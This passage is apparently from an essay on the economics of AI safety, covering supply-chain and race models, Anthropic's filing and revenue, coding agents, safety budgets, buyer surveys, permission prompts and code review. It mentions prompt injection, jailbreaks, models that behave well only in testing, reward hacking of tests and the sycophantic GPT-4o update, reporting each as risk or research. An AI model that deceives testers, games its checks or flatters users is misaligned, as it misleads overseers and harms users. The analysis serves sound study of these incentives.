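4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

A business's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, not the number of firms, and k is the amount the business adds. As before, ρ measures how well the provider's data carries over to the business's tasks. The scale of accident costs is b, and β measures how quickly those costs fall as data accumulates. The cost the business would still bear with a perfectly trained model is a.

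Each business adds data until the saving from fewer accidents equals the price of another data point, λ. This gives it a target for total effective safety data:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is the profit a business loses when its unit cost rises by one. If the provider's training falls short of the target, the business makes up the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profits, because a business gains from taking a competitor's sales but the industry as a whole does not. In Tsoy's formulas, A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times its industry-best value, where m is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With m = 5, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, this factor is 2.33, and each business aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profits.

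Adding competitors does not always make products safer. With the same values, going from two businesses to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each has a smaller share of the market and so gains less from cutting its costs. The 53% excess is relative to the target that would be best for the industry. If we also count what consumers gain from cheaper products, the five businesses' targets are about 3% too low. This comparison still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

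The provider bears no accident costs in the main version of the model, so its only return on safety training is the higher fee. It may invest too little because the businesses keep part of the gain. This problem is smaller with a flat subscription than with a charge per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies often bill), because a per-token charge raises the business's cost for each extra sale. The provider can also invest more than would be best for industry profits if it does so much safety training that the businesses stop doing their own. Its fees then reflect each business's wish to take sales from the others.

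Tsoy considers several ways for a government to increase safety:

| Intervention | Effect on total safety training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for each business's model | Rises if the minimum is above what the models already reach | Businesses may stop using the AI system |
| Audited minimum for the provider's model | Rises only if the minimum takes the provider past the businesses' own target | The provider may leave the market |
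| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidy for the businesses' training | Rises if they do any | Needs public money |
| Subsidy for the provider's training | Rises if the businesses do none | Needs public money |

An audit of the provider can therefore have little effect on safety. If the businesses are still training their own copies, a modest requirement makes the provider do more safety training and the businesses do correspondingly less, so customers get the same level of safety as before. The requirement may still be worth having, because the provider trains once for everyone. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

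### Which safety problems fit which model

Tsoy's model and the race models make nearly opposite assumptions. In Tsoy's model, safety training costs money but takes no time, and it never makes the AI system less useful. Accidents fall predictably as data accumulates, and the business that buys safety avoids the cost of accidents. No business gains a large enough advantage from AI access to drive competitors out. In the race models, being first is worth a great deal, safety slows a firm down, and much of the harm falls on others.

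Tsoy's assumptions fit bad advice from a chatbot well, along with many of the errors an agent makes in a customer's files. They fit prompt injection less well. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker. Customers want protection, but attackers adapt, so doubling the safety data may not bring the predictable improvement that the formula assumes.

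Different jailbreaks, in which a user gets an AI model to give help its developer has forbidden, fit different economic models. Tsoy's model includes training an AI model to refuse to help with misconduct. A travel agency has a reason to pay for that training if a jailbroken chatbot could embarrass it. But if a jailbroken model helps somebody build a weapon, most of the victims will be strangers to the agency, so it will pay only as much as the law or its reputation requires.

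An AI model that behaves well only during testing fits the race models better, because customers can hardly detect the fault and investigating it may delay a release. Loss of control over a highly capable system also fits them, for the additional reason that the harm could reach every competitor. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the supply-chain model does not show that customers would pay to prevent loss of control.

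The race models overstate the tradeoff between speed and safety for some other safety work. An agent that reliably does what researchers ask needs less supervision, so making it reliable can speed a developer up. For that work, the tradeoff may hardly exist. It is more realistic for long pre-release tests, or for delaying a system's training until researchers understand it better.

A single developer can be in both situations at once, selling dependable agents to businesses while racing other developers to build a much more capable system. Customers may then get better products every year while the risk of catastrophe rises. Their spending may add to that risk, because revenue from reliable agents can pay for more chips, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner.

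### The evidence for the models

There is less evidence for these models than their algebra might suggest. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, reported that direct studies of AI safety investment were lacking. The 2026 edition states that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. This is a reasonable description of the incentive, but not a measure of how much safety work companies have given up because of it.

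The best test would track a developer's safety spending over time to see whether it falls when a rival catches up, or rises when customers start to demand safer products. Outsiders rarely have the records to do this, but companies' public decisions are a partial substitute. Some companies have held models back, which is hard to explain if companies always put speed first but easier to explain if a bad release would have driven customers away. Tsoy's model also needs testing, because its conclusions about what businesses will pay come from theory rather than observed purchases, although its accident curve is based on research into how AI systems learn.

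## Company accounts and research records: where the revenue comes from and where the work goes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026) is probably the best financial record of a leading AI developer. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Independent accountants must audit the annual figures, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so the filing deserves more trust than a press release. The audit requirement doesn't cover figures for part of a year. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 and 10 November and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November.

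### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The first amendment added third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, more than in the previous six months.

Most of this revenue comes from usage. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment researcher's profile of the company that draws on the amended filing, attributes 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to consumption-based pricing and 21% to subscriptions. Under consumption-based pricing, customers pay for each token the model reads or writes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

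At those prices, a short question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs just under two cents. An agent that reads 3 million tokens of a customer's code and writes 100,000 tokens costs $14 before discounts, or several hundred times as much. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that as customers deploy more agents to complete more steps, they use more tokens per task and Anthropic's income rises.

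Large customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Over the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each and accounted for 74% of the total, according to Sacra, while roughly 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). This growth is very fast, but it started from a small base and doesn't show what the customers value.

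More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Prices for existing models fall quickly, and Anthropic estimates that price cuts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Sacra reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them when a new release does a task better.

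These figures suggest that a developer loses a lot of business if its models fall behind. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. The figures do not prove that customers are indifferent to safety, because new models come with new safety training as well as new abilities.

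### What the revenue has to cover

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 57% of revenue, down from twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That $70.7 billion is about double the company's revenue over the previous twelve months.

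Anthropic cannot cut most of these bills if customers reduce their usage, which they can do at short notice. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the main risks in the filing. Sacra puts contracted revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn at $13.8 billion, less than the company took in during the third quarter. A company in this position has a strong reason to assign additional researchers and chips to work that will sell.

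Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is misleading because $94.3 billion of it came from financial instruments that convert into shares, which became more expensive on paper as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss, which includes the cost of research, was only $1.26 billion. Customers therefore now cover most of Anthropic's spending on research of every kind, including safety research.

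Investors fund expansion. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A private placement raised another $26 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the investors as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or sell computing services, so they stand to gain as suppliers when AI developers buy more compute.

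### Booked revenue and run rate

News reports often give much larger revenue figures than company accounts do. Accounts show booked revenue, which is what a company earned over a period, while news reports often use annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned nothing before that. Sacra puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice the $4.59 billion the company booked that year.

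For a fast-growing company, the two should differ. If the run rate grows by a constant percentage from R₀ at the start of the year to R₁ at the end, then

booked revenue = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀)

Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. With R₀ = 1 and R₁ = 9, the formula gives booked revenue of $3.6 billion.

The actual figure was higher because much of the growth came early. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) gives run rates of $1.4 billion in March, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. Inc. Russia (2025), citing Reuters, reports almost $7 billion for October. Joining all these points with straight lines gives a little over $4 billion for the year, reasonably close to the booked $4.59 billion, so there is no sign that the run rates were inflated.

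The 2026 figures are also consistent. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, which falls between Sacra's annualised figures of $65 billion for July and $80 billion for the end of October. The October figure is Sacra's own estimate. Annualising revenue assumes that customers will keep buying at the recent pace, and Morningstar's analyst calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

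OpenAI has filed no comparable public accounts. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to an audited statement leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* sensibly treats the figure as reported, not filed. More recently, an unnamed Reuters source, cited by The Paypers, said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment.

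### How much of it is coding

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a customer's code, edits files, runs tests and produces changes for a person to review. Its annualized revenue was almost $1 billion in October 2025, according to a Reuters source cited by Inc. Russia. That was about a seventh of Anthropic's total at the time. Inter Capital, an investment site, puts the figure at $2.5 billion by February 2026.

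These figures are unaudited and probably understate what customers spend on coding, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. Anysphere, which makes one such tool, Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Adding that to Claude Code's figure would count some money twice, because Cursor pays model developers from its own revenue. OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT subscriptions, so Codex's revenue is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

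| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in a public filing, which require an audit |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Interim accounts in a public filing, which require no audit |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Leaked audited statement |
| Anthropic's run rate, October 2026 | $80 billion | Estimate by Sacra |
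| OpenAI's run rate, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source |
| Claude Code's run rate, February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Unaudited, from Inter Capital |
| Cursor's run rate, November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Company announcement, unaudited |

Sacra breaks Anthropic's revenue down by billing method and customer size, not by type of work. Coding clearly earns Anthropic billions of dollars a year, but its exact share of revenue is uncertain.

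### Why a better coding agent pays twice

Coding agents suit a developer's business for three reasons. First, under the pricing already described, long tasks bring in more money because they use many tokens.

The second is that a computer can check much of the work. A developer can give a model a programming task, run tests on its solution and reward the model if they pass. The developer can repeat this across a huge number of tasks without paying a person to grade each answer. The tests are imperfect, and a model may learn to game them, but most other professional work, such as writing legal briefs, can't be checked as cheaply because it has no test suite.

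The third reason is that AI research involves a lot of programming. An agent that fixes a bank's software can also fix the software that trains the next model. Anthropic's engineers now ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This probably saves considerable labour, but it does not mean they make progress eight times as fast, because some of the code may be trivial or need rewriting.

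The same investment can earn revenue and automate capability work. Suppose an improvement to a coding agent costs 10, brings in 7 from customers and saves the developer 5 in its own research. Neither benefit alone covers the cost, but together they come to 12, so the developer goes ahead.

Internal use takes chips that could be serving customers. In April 2026, Anthropic's internal usage was worth more at customer prices than its monthly personnel costs. Anthropic could not necessarily have sold all of that usage, but when chips are scarce, heavy internal use is good evidence that a developer expects the research to be worth more than the sales it gives up.

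### Whether safety work pays twice

Some safety work is useful to both customers and the developer. One example is a tool that finds security flaws in code, such as Claude Security, which Anthropic is testing with its enterprise customers. Another is work against reward hacking.

Safeguards against misuse can earn money indirectly, by making a model fit to sell. According to Sacra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable widely but restricts Mythos to trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If Anthropic would not have released the model widely without Fable's safeguards, then the safeguards opened up most of the market. Few of Fable's customers may care about them, and some probably find them annoying, but the developer still has a commercial reason to build them. A developer willing to sell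 the model without safeguards would not have this reason, so it depends on the developer's release policy and on the law and public opinion behind that policy.

Other safety work, such as enforcing usage rules, can reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Removing them all would lose Anthropic that revenue but would free chips that other customers might pay to use. Much of the rule-breaking may have little to do with safety, possibly including distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on Claude's output. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue distillation brings in.

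Work meant for outsiders often earns nothing directly. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to prove that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A regulator might one day use something like it to confirm which model a company is running. Anthropic published the specification and code but has no plans to deploy the prototype internally or at another lab. The release may bring Anthropic goodwill, but it earns no per-token revenue.

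Alignment research on future systems is hard to turn into income for a different reason. An agent could save researchers time on it, as it does on capability work, but the result may not improve today's product, and developers often lack an automatic check they could use to train agents to do the research well. Experiments with automated alignment researchers have used problems with a clear score, and a later section examines what they can establish. For now, the double return seems strongest where safety work makes an agent more dependable in ways that both customers and the developer's own staff notice.

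### What Anthropic told investors about automated research

Anthropic describes automated research as both an opportunity and a danger. In the amendment of 2 November, it warned that using AI to speed up its research could advance its models faster than it can develop, test and implement suitable safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It added that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

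Anthropic's safety policy sets a risk threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is also close to a doubling.

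The decision should create some demand for safety work. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), relaying Gizmodo, lists the measures planned under Anthropic's policy past this point, including wider monitoring of its models, stronger infrastructure and more testing. The developer itself pays for this work, and its obligation grows as its models become more capable. But Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. In early November it was considering a stricter version that would require people to review decisions in some research and development processes, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

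On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of future ones. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary. If that is right, safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capability researchers can. This head start is short, but it is an unusual case of a company giving safety automation priority over capability automation.

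In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original filing less favourably. In his view, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns investors that its safeguards may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

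It is hard to judge what managers believe from a prospectus. Lawyers write risk warnings broadly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so a warning that research may advance faster than safeguards does not mean that managers expect it to. But a company trying to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its willingness to give up profits. The admission that Anthropic had been slow to recognise past acceleration deserves more weight because it concerns something that had already happened.

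### The missing figure for safety

The published financial figures, including those in Sacra's profile, do not show how much Anthropic spends on safety or earns from it. The compute figure combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of other work, including research, so it does not show safety spending separately. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development costs, but not to divide them between capability and safety.

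Customers pay for safety training as part of the price of a model, just as car buyers pay for brakes, even though there is no separate revenue figure for safety. This single price makes it hard to tell whether customers would pay more for better safety, or how much safety they would give up for a discount.

A figure for safety spending would also be easy to manipulate. One company could count all its reliability work as safety, even though it would do that work anyway to keep customers. Another could count only research on catastrophic risks and appear to care much less about safety, even if both companies did the same work. A useful disclosure would have to define its categories and put mixed work in a separate one.

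Financial analysts care about safety mainly as a source of costs. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to look for information about safety incidents, governance and testing, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit Anthropic's revenue from its most capable models. Investors with these concerns might support enough safety work to avoid lawsuits and lost customers, but they have less reason to support work whose benefits go to people outside the company.

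Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated public purpose. This structure allows spending that does not maximise profit, but the duty is general and sets no minimum budget for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised continued investment in safety research, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise at length, but the quoted remarks include no spending figure.

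### What AI companies publish

Published papers also indicate where research effort goes. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or roughly one in eight. They compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities.

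Corporate research increasingly focused on the period before a product's release, especially on alignment, testing and evaluation. Attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive product features, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and copyright.

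Companies published a good deal on alignment, which the economic theory predicts they will neglect, and little on hallucinations, which annoy paying customers every day. This appears to contradict the theory, perhaps because "alignment" includes work that customers want, such as the research on human feedback mentioned earlier.

Secrecy may explain more of it. A company that reduces hallucinations has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and research on how a product harms its users could help those users sue. Companies also control the data on how people use their products, so outside researchers cannot easily do the missing research themselves. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to that data. If companies keep their most commercially useful safety work private, a count of papers will overstate alignment's share of the total.

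Counting papers also treats one that took a person a week the same as one that took a large team two years. The one-in-eight figure is a share of papers, so it doesn't measure the share of a company's staff or compute that goes to safety. The data end in March 2025, before agents took over much of the coding inside AI companies. If agents now make papers less work to produce, the number of papers will become an even worse measure of effort.

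### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI made the clearest public promise of resources for alignment by any leading developer. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up its work with large amounts of compute. OpenAI thus promised to fund safety automation years before its agents could do much research.

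OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. That is much less than 20% of all the compute OpenAI would later have. If its total compute grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of the new total, even if the team used all of it at once.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

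Leike was in a position to know what his team received, and his public account is consistent with what the unnamed sources said, though former employees may have had grievances and other teams at OpenAI also did safety work. OpenAI had not published regular figures that outsiders could check. The alignment team also had no customer whose payments would stop if the chips went elsewhere, so it could cite only a promise when it needed compute, while product researchers could cite the revenue they expected to bring in.

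## Studies of buyers: what they say about trust and what they do

OpenAI's alignment team had no customers to back its requests for chips. People who make agents secure and reliable should be in a stronger position, because businesses regularly tell pollsters that risk keeps them from using agents more. But these businesses' behaviour is hard to reconcile with their answers.

### What businesses say

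McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026*. Nearly two-thirds of respondents cited security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 91% of business leaders named data security, privacy and risk, taken together, as the top influence on their AI plans.

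The percentages are lower when a survey lists these worries separately. In a Harvard Business Review survey that Fortune (2025) covered, respondents named cybersecurity and privacy most often as a main challenge, at 31%, compared with 23% for the quality of data outputs and 22% for business processes that were not ready.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group for McKinsey in *The state of AI in 2026*. In May and June 2026, they questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries, at all levels of their organisations. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller organisations. Cost stands out as a constraint in this survey, with about 20% saying that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI.

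The choice of respondents probably explains part of the difference. Everyone in the trust survey was responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and people who manage risk tend to cite it. Answers also depend on whether the question is about AI in general or agents in particular. McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization*, which draws on a survey of more than 10,000 leaders, lists legal and ethical risk among the top barriers to AI, along with concerns about AI itself and organisational problems. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* reports that when McKinsey asked leaders what was holding back agents, they named change management and siloed ways of working.

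### Why a stated worry is weak evidence of demand

In these surveys, a manager can call security her top concern without saying what she would give up for it. Researchers would learn more by asking her to choose between, say, an agent at $100 a month and one at $130 that makes half as many unauthorised changes, and then varying the price.

A worried firm also has alternatives to buying a safer product. It can restrict agents in sensitive work, as 43% of KPMG's respondents had done by defining high-risk uses where agents may not act alone. The lost sales give the supplier some reason to make agents safer, but the buyer has not paid for any safety. The firm can also do nothing. McKinsey's trust survey found that, for almost every type of risk, more respondents considered the risk relevant than were actively reducing it. Only about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident, so most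 had no incident of their own from which to judge the value of protection.

Meanwhile, companies continue to adopt AI. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, found that the share of workers with company-approved AI tools rose from under 40% to around 60% in a year.

The wording is also too broad to show which kind of safety respondents want. "Security and risk" covers both leaked customer records and models with hidden goals, and most respondents were probably thinking of problems closer to leaked records.

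### What users do when an agent asks permission

Anthropic built Claude Code to ask for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users switch this off more often as they gain experience. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

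The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, provided users can see problems as they happen.

Growing trust could explain the rise in automatic approval, but so could users slowly adjusting a cautious default to their own taste. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

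Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them, and the high rate does not prove carelessness. Hyrax, a blog relaying Anthropic's figures, describes a more revealing test with 1,053 dangerous commands, in which human testers caught 143 (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

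Users do think about some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, perhaps because they care more about the plan than about each of the many commands they are asked to approve.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, Claude decides which actions need no approval, and safeguards check them before they run. Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode because an agent that rarely stops for permission can run for longer and use more tokens. The company also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, though the busiest programmers may have switched first. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written by Gomes and McPeak and published by a competitor, the maker of Cursor, also says that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both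 companies sell products meant to solve this problem, so outside replication would be valuable, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss as marketing.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks and has "dangerously" in its name. Two customers in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, valued this safeguard because it let them supervise less. One, an engineer at the software company Gusto, had watched constant prompts slow his team down. The other left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning.

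### When code outruns the people who check it

Companies face the same shortage of attention on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

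The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted the tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate was that the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose for themselves when to start and how heavily to use AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

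The number of reviewers did not keep up:

| Measure | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

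Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating review. He et al. find no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after an AI-written change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain, so the study cannot rule out slower damage.

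The company placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry. Review is also limited in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, where most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affect the output of finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete and coding agents together raised commits (recorded bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total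 use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-made output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage with equal weights (the weights are invented here), output is

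Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code arriving at the stage and H is the human effort available there, and both start at 1. If agents produce ten times as much code and H stays the same, output rises by only 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it noticeably further. If the firm then doubles H, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Once code is plentiful, almost all the value comes from easing the limit on human effort.

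The data leave out software that companies write for internal use and include only indirect measures of quality. The flat use of new apps may also mean that people have not found them yet or don't want them.

### What a firm would pay to check less

With an agent that needs less checking, a firm can reduce the work of its human reviewers without hiring more of them. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes a code change for $10, a reviewer who catches every fault costs $50 per change, and each undetected fault costs the firm $2,000.

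If 5% of the agent's changes are faulty, skipping review costs an expected $100 per change, so the firm reviews everything and pays $60 per change. If only 1% are faulty, skipping review costs an expected $20, so the firm stops reviewing and its total cost falls to $30. The firm would therefore pay up to four times the original price for the more reliable agent, an extra $30 per change. This reliability is worth more as reviewers become scarcer.

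This is a strong commercial reason to build dependable agents, but it is limited as a source of safety in two ways. The $2,000 excludes damage to third parties, which the firm can ignore unless the law makes it pay. The firm also has to know that the error rate is 1%, and it can best measure that rate by continuing the review it wants to stop.

There is less evidence on whether buyers change suppliers for safety reasons. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped Cursor in February 2026, after Claude Code had become dominant there, but they do not report why. Performance is a plausible reason. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Sacra also describes companies moving work to whichever new release does it better. Safety could still play a part that is hard to detect,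 because a firm that leaves a supplier after an agent damaged its files might give poor performance as the reason.

### When users prefer the worse behaviour

In the cases so far, buyers wanted roughly the right thing but struggled to tell whether they were getting it. Sycophancy is a harder case because users often like a model that flatters them or agrees with them when it should not.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small trial had suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers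 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead.

User demand had thus directly influenced training and made the model worse. Public complaints then helped get the update withdrawn, so users do object to flattery when it is blatant enough.

People are worse at resisting subtler flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human ratings of the kind developers use in training. People were more likely to favour a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

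In their 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. To test how this affects users, they ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

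Later that year, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,285 participants in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. People preferred chatbots that agreed with their politics to chatbots that challenged them, and brief conversations with the agreeable ones made their views more extreme. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so a customer who relied on that impression to choose an unbiased model would choose a sycophantic one.

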